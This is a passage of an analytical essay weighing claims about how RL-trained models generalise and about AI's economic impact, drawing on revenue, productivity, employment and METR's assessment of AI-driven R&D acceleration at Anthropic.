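They also found that a training environment did not need to resemble a new task to help with it. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than a simulation of household chores did, though the chores look much more like laboratory work. Environments worked better if they gave the model more information to sort through and required more planning. Even adding irrelevant details to an environment helped the model on other tasks. Making training tasks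 look more like office work may therefore improve generalisation less than one would expect.

The subject of the training matters as well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports that RL on maths, code and science transfers well, while RL on abstract logic hardly helps elsewhere. It attributes this to the large amount of maths, code and science in pre-training text, which means RL mostly brings out what the model has already learned. But in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), a model trained with RL on maths alone gained little outside maths, though it kept its other skills better than one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

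Sutskever's claim about poor generalisation therefore holds up fairly well for small models with narrow training. The experiments with Qwen, Gemma and Meta's small model provide little evidence about Amodei's forecast, because those models were trained in only one or two areas and the largest companies train on many. A more direct test would train one copy of a large model on eval-inspired tasks and give another copy the same amount of training on different tasks. People would then judge the real work of both. Only a few companies could afford this, and they have little commercial reason to publish the result.

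### Single-mindedness

Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen used fewer methods to answer questions after RL on maths, which bears on Sutskever's whimsical suggestion. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after the training, and grouped the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, Qwen used three methods before RL and binary search all 16 times afterwards.

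RL did make the model more uniform, but that doesn't mean it made the model unaware, because settling on a method that works is part of getting better at something. About 13% of the answers after RL also used a method absent from the model's earlier answers to the same question.

The two-bug loop, which happens over several exchanges with a user, may have a simpler cause. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the field was still moving towards training models on longer exchanges with users instead of single requests. A model trained mostly on single requests will have had little practice at checking whether its latest fix has brought back an earlier bug.

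## Was the economic impact behind, and is it still?

AI's economic impact can mean at least four things, each of which can change without the others: the revenue of AI companies, the number of people and firms that use their products, output per hour worked, and the number of people employed.

Suppose an accounting firm starts paying $20,000 a year for a model that drafts tax returns. The AI company's revenue rises immediately, even if the drafts are useless. If the drafts are good and the accountants prepare more returns in the same hours, productivity rises and nobody loses a job. If they don't use the saved time for work, productivity stays the same. The owner might also stop hiring trainees, expecting the model to do their work soon, so employment can fall before the model saves any time. A student who uses a free chatbot adds to the number of users but has almost no effect on revenue,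 productivity or employment.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

Patel thinks AI had little impact because the models were not good enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. He argued that firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is costly. An AI should be easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could start another with the same abilities. If models could do what knowledge workers do, firms would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

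Patel quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asked how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes argued that a human-level AI could do whatever they do. An immigrant engineer finds out what needs doing, learns the local way of doing it and asks when she is stuck, so firms don't have to reorganise before she can start work.

Some obstacles have nothing to do with ability, though. A human engineer can sign a contract and answer for her mistakes in court, and payroll systems, insurance and laws already exist for employees like her. A firm that gives a model access to customers' records has to work out who is liable for a leak. Copies of a model also share its faults, so the same mistake could occur in every office on the same day. A careful firm might therefore take longer to approve an AI than to hire an equally able person.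 But such obstacles seem unlikely to hold back most of a market worth trillions of dollars for long.

Patel also wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower, a factor of 10,000. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's was roughly $3.5 billion, judging by The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which put the latest figure at almost three times that of a year earlier. At that rate, the two companies together brought in about $20 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, the factor is 1,000, and even the $50 trillion that Patel later gave for all wages makes it only 2,500.

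This correction barely weakens his argument, since a thousandfold shortfall is still enormous. A bigger weakness is that he compares revenue with wages. If several companies sold models that could do a $50,000 job, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them, which might be $500. The sellers would then earn a hundredth of the wage even though the models did all the work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) also expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep prices below the value of the work.

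When Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei in February 2026, Amodei replied that diffusion was real but fast. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is very easy for a developer to set up, but start-ups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food does. The large company has to put the product through legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders have to explain to people two levels below them why they want to spend $50 million. Then somebody has to roll it out to 3,000 developers. Even so, Amodei said, large firms were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

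He also pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. These must be annualised rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it cannot have reached $9 billion for 2025. Still, quarterly revenue more than tripled between those two quarters.

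Amodei and Patel disagree less than it first seems. Amodei said he did not believe current models were "basically at AGI", or human-level AI, and Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight delay. They differ on how much of the shortfall in economic impact comes from that delay.

Users who face few obstacles, such as freelancers and small start-ups, can help show whether slow adoption or weak models limited the economic impact. If slow adoption was the main cause, these users should have been gaining a great deal in 2025 while large firms lagged. If the models lacked ability, even the keenest users should have gained little, and spending should have jumped when better models came out.

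Patel's own experience suggests that the models lacked some abilities. He had spent years building tools with language models for his podcast, and he needed nobody's approval to use them. He said the models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job on tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He could not help them improve the way he could help an employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei's figures for coding are stronger evidence, because he is on the other side of the argument. AI companies face some of the lowest barriers to using AI, since their staff build the tools. Yet Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of only 15–20% in February 2026, and perhaps 5% six months earlier. Sutskever's interview fell between those dates. Patel was largely right about 2025, because if some of the best-placed users were gaining so little, faster adoption elsewhere would probably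 not have produced a large economic effect.

### Revenue since the interview

Revenue has changed the most since then. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In the third quarter it was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year before. OpenAI's $10 billion brings the two companies to $27 billion for the quarter, more than five times their total in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, annual wages of $20 trillion are just under 200 times the companies' annual revenue, down from a factor of 1,000.

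In December 2025, Patel expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year.

The surge is also evidence about why the economic impact lagged. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in three months in the spring, so its customers cannot all have been held up by years of reorganisation. Firms evidently buy quickly once they think a model is worth buying. That fits both Patel's claim that models weren't capable enough and Amodei's claim that adoption is fast, but it fits badly with the view that firms will need decades to absorb AI.

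Revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an outside estimate, puts the company's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. At that pace, it would slightly more than double in a year. Amodei had spoken of tenfold growth each year, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

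Lower prices account for some of this. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while customers used its models more. Revenue can therefore understate the growth in use.

Anthropic's revenue can also overstate the benefit to customers. Most of it comes from tokens, the units of data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An agent that works for hours and fails can therefore earn the company as much as one that succeeds. Customers will presumably stop paying for failures eventually, but a year of rapid growth is too short to show how many will.

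Profits have been less impressive, as Sutskever expected. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Without share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit.

### Use and productivity

OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products in September 2026. Its users increased by about half while its quarterly revenue nearly tripled, so most of the revenue growth must have come from people and firms paying more.

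Estimates of the share of firms that use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In early autumn 2025, roughly one US firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% said that their firms used AI. Yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though executives may not notice small effects. The survey came before the surge in spending in spring 2026, so it better describes the economy Sutskever was talking about than the present one.

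US productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour of work, grew by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's first estimate for the previous year was 1.9%. The 0.2-point difference is too small to mean much, since statisticians often revise such figures by more.

The latest quarter looks better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised figure, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months and would rise by 3.6% if that pace lasted a year. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the bureau's release did not explain the rise.

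Economists disagree about how much of the growth comes from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and that AI was starting to pay off. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote at about the same time that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. This is hard to settle because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The later figures offer little support for Brynjolfsson's view, since they show growth of 2.1%, slower than the 2.7% he took as the start of a take-off.

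A large effect was unlikely to show up in the national figures yet, even if AI was very useful to the people paying for it. Suppose customers get $3 of extra output for every dollar they pay Anthropic and OpenAI, and all of them are American. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the gain would be about $320 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US output. Many customers are actually abroad, so the effect on US productivity would be smaller.

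### Jobs

The clearest signs of an effect on employment are among young people. A paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Comparing exposed jobs with others removes the effect of anything that hits all young workers equally, such as a weak economy, but not of anything that hits the exposed jobs harder, such as the rise in interest rates after technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. The gap can also overstate the number of jobs lost. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, so the gap widens even though she has a job.

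A Banque de France study, *Generative AI* (October 2026), found a similar pattern in France: since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. This makes a purely American cause less likely, though interest rates rose in France too. Permanent employees are also hard to dismiss there, so firms may be avoiding permanent contracts simply because they are unsure what AI will do.

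The largest estimate is also the hardest to attribute to AI. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the gap comes from people firms never hired, and names AI only as a possible cause.

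That estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. Models also can hardly have been doing the work of hundreds of thousands of missing employees by April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Two years later, METR still found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Employers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve, but that would be an effect of forecasts about AI, not of its usefulness.

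### AI research as an early case

If AI speeds up any kind of work, it should speed up AI research early, because the people doing it write software, can check many of their results automatically and know the models well. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

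METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

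METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen only 20% without AI, so AI would be making progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be. That is far more than Amodei's February estimate of 15–20%, although he and METR were not measuring quite the same thing.

Because the estimate rests on evals, it may overstate how much faster the models are becoming useful. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also doubts how well the finding applies to more complex real-world work. Outsiders cannot check much of the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

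Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious reason to look fast. But METR, which took no payment, thought the company had earlier been too cautious about the effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

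The amount of code researchers produce would be a worse measure than eval scores. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter considered a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If that work can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double the amount of research. Another commenter described testing more product ideas because code had become easier to produce, but finding good ones about as often as before.

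By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own work. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

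A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He had more reason to be enthusiastic than the staff who wrote the safety report, but both accounts could be true. If improvements become harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and a steadily rising index would not show that help.
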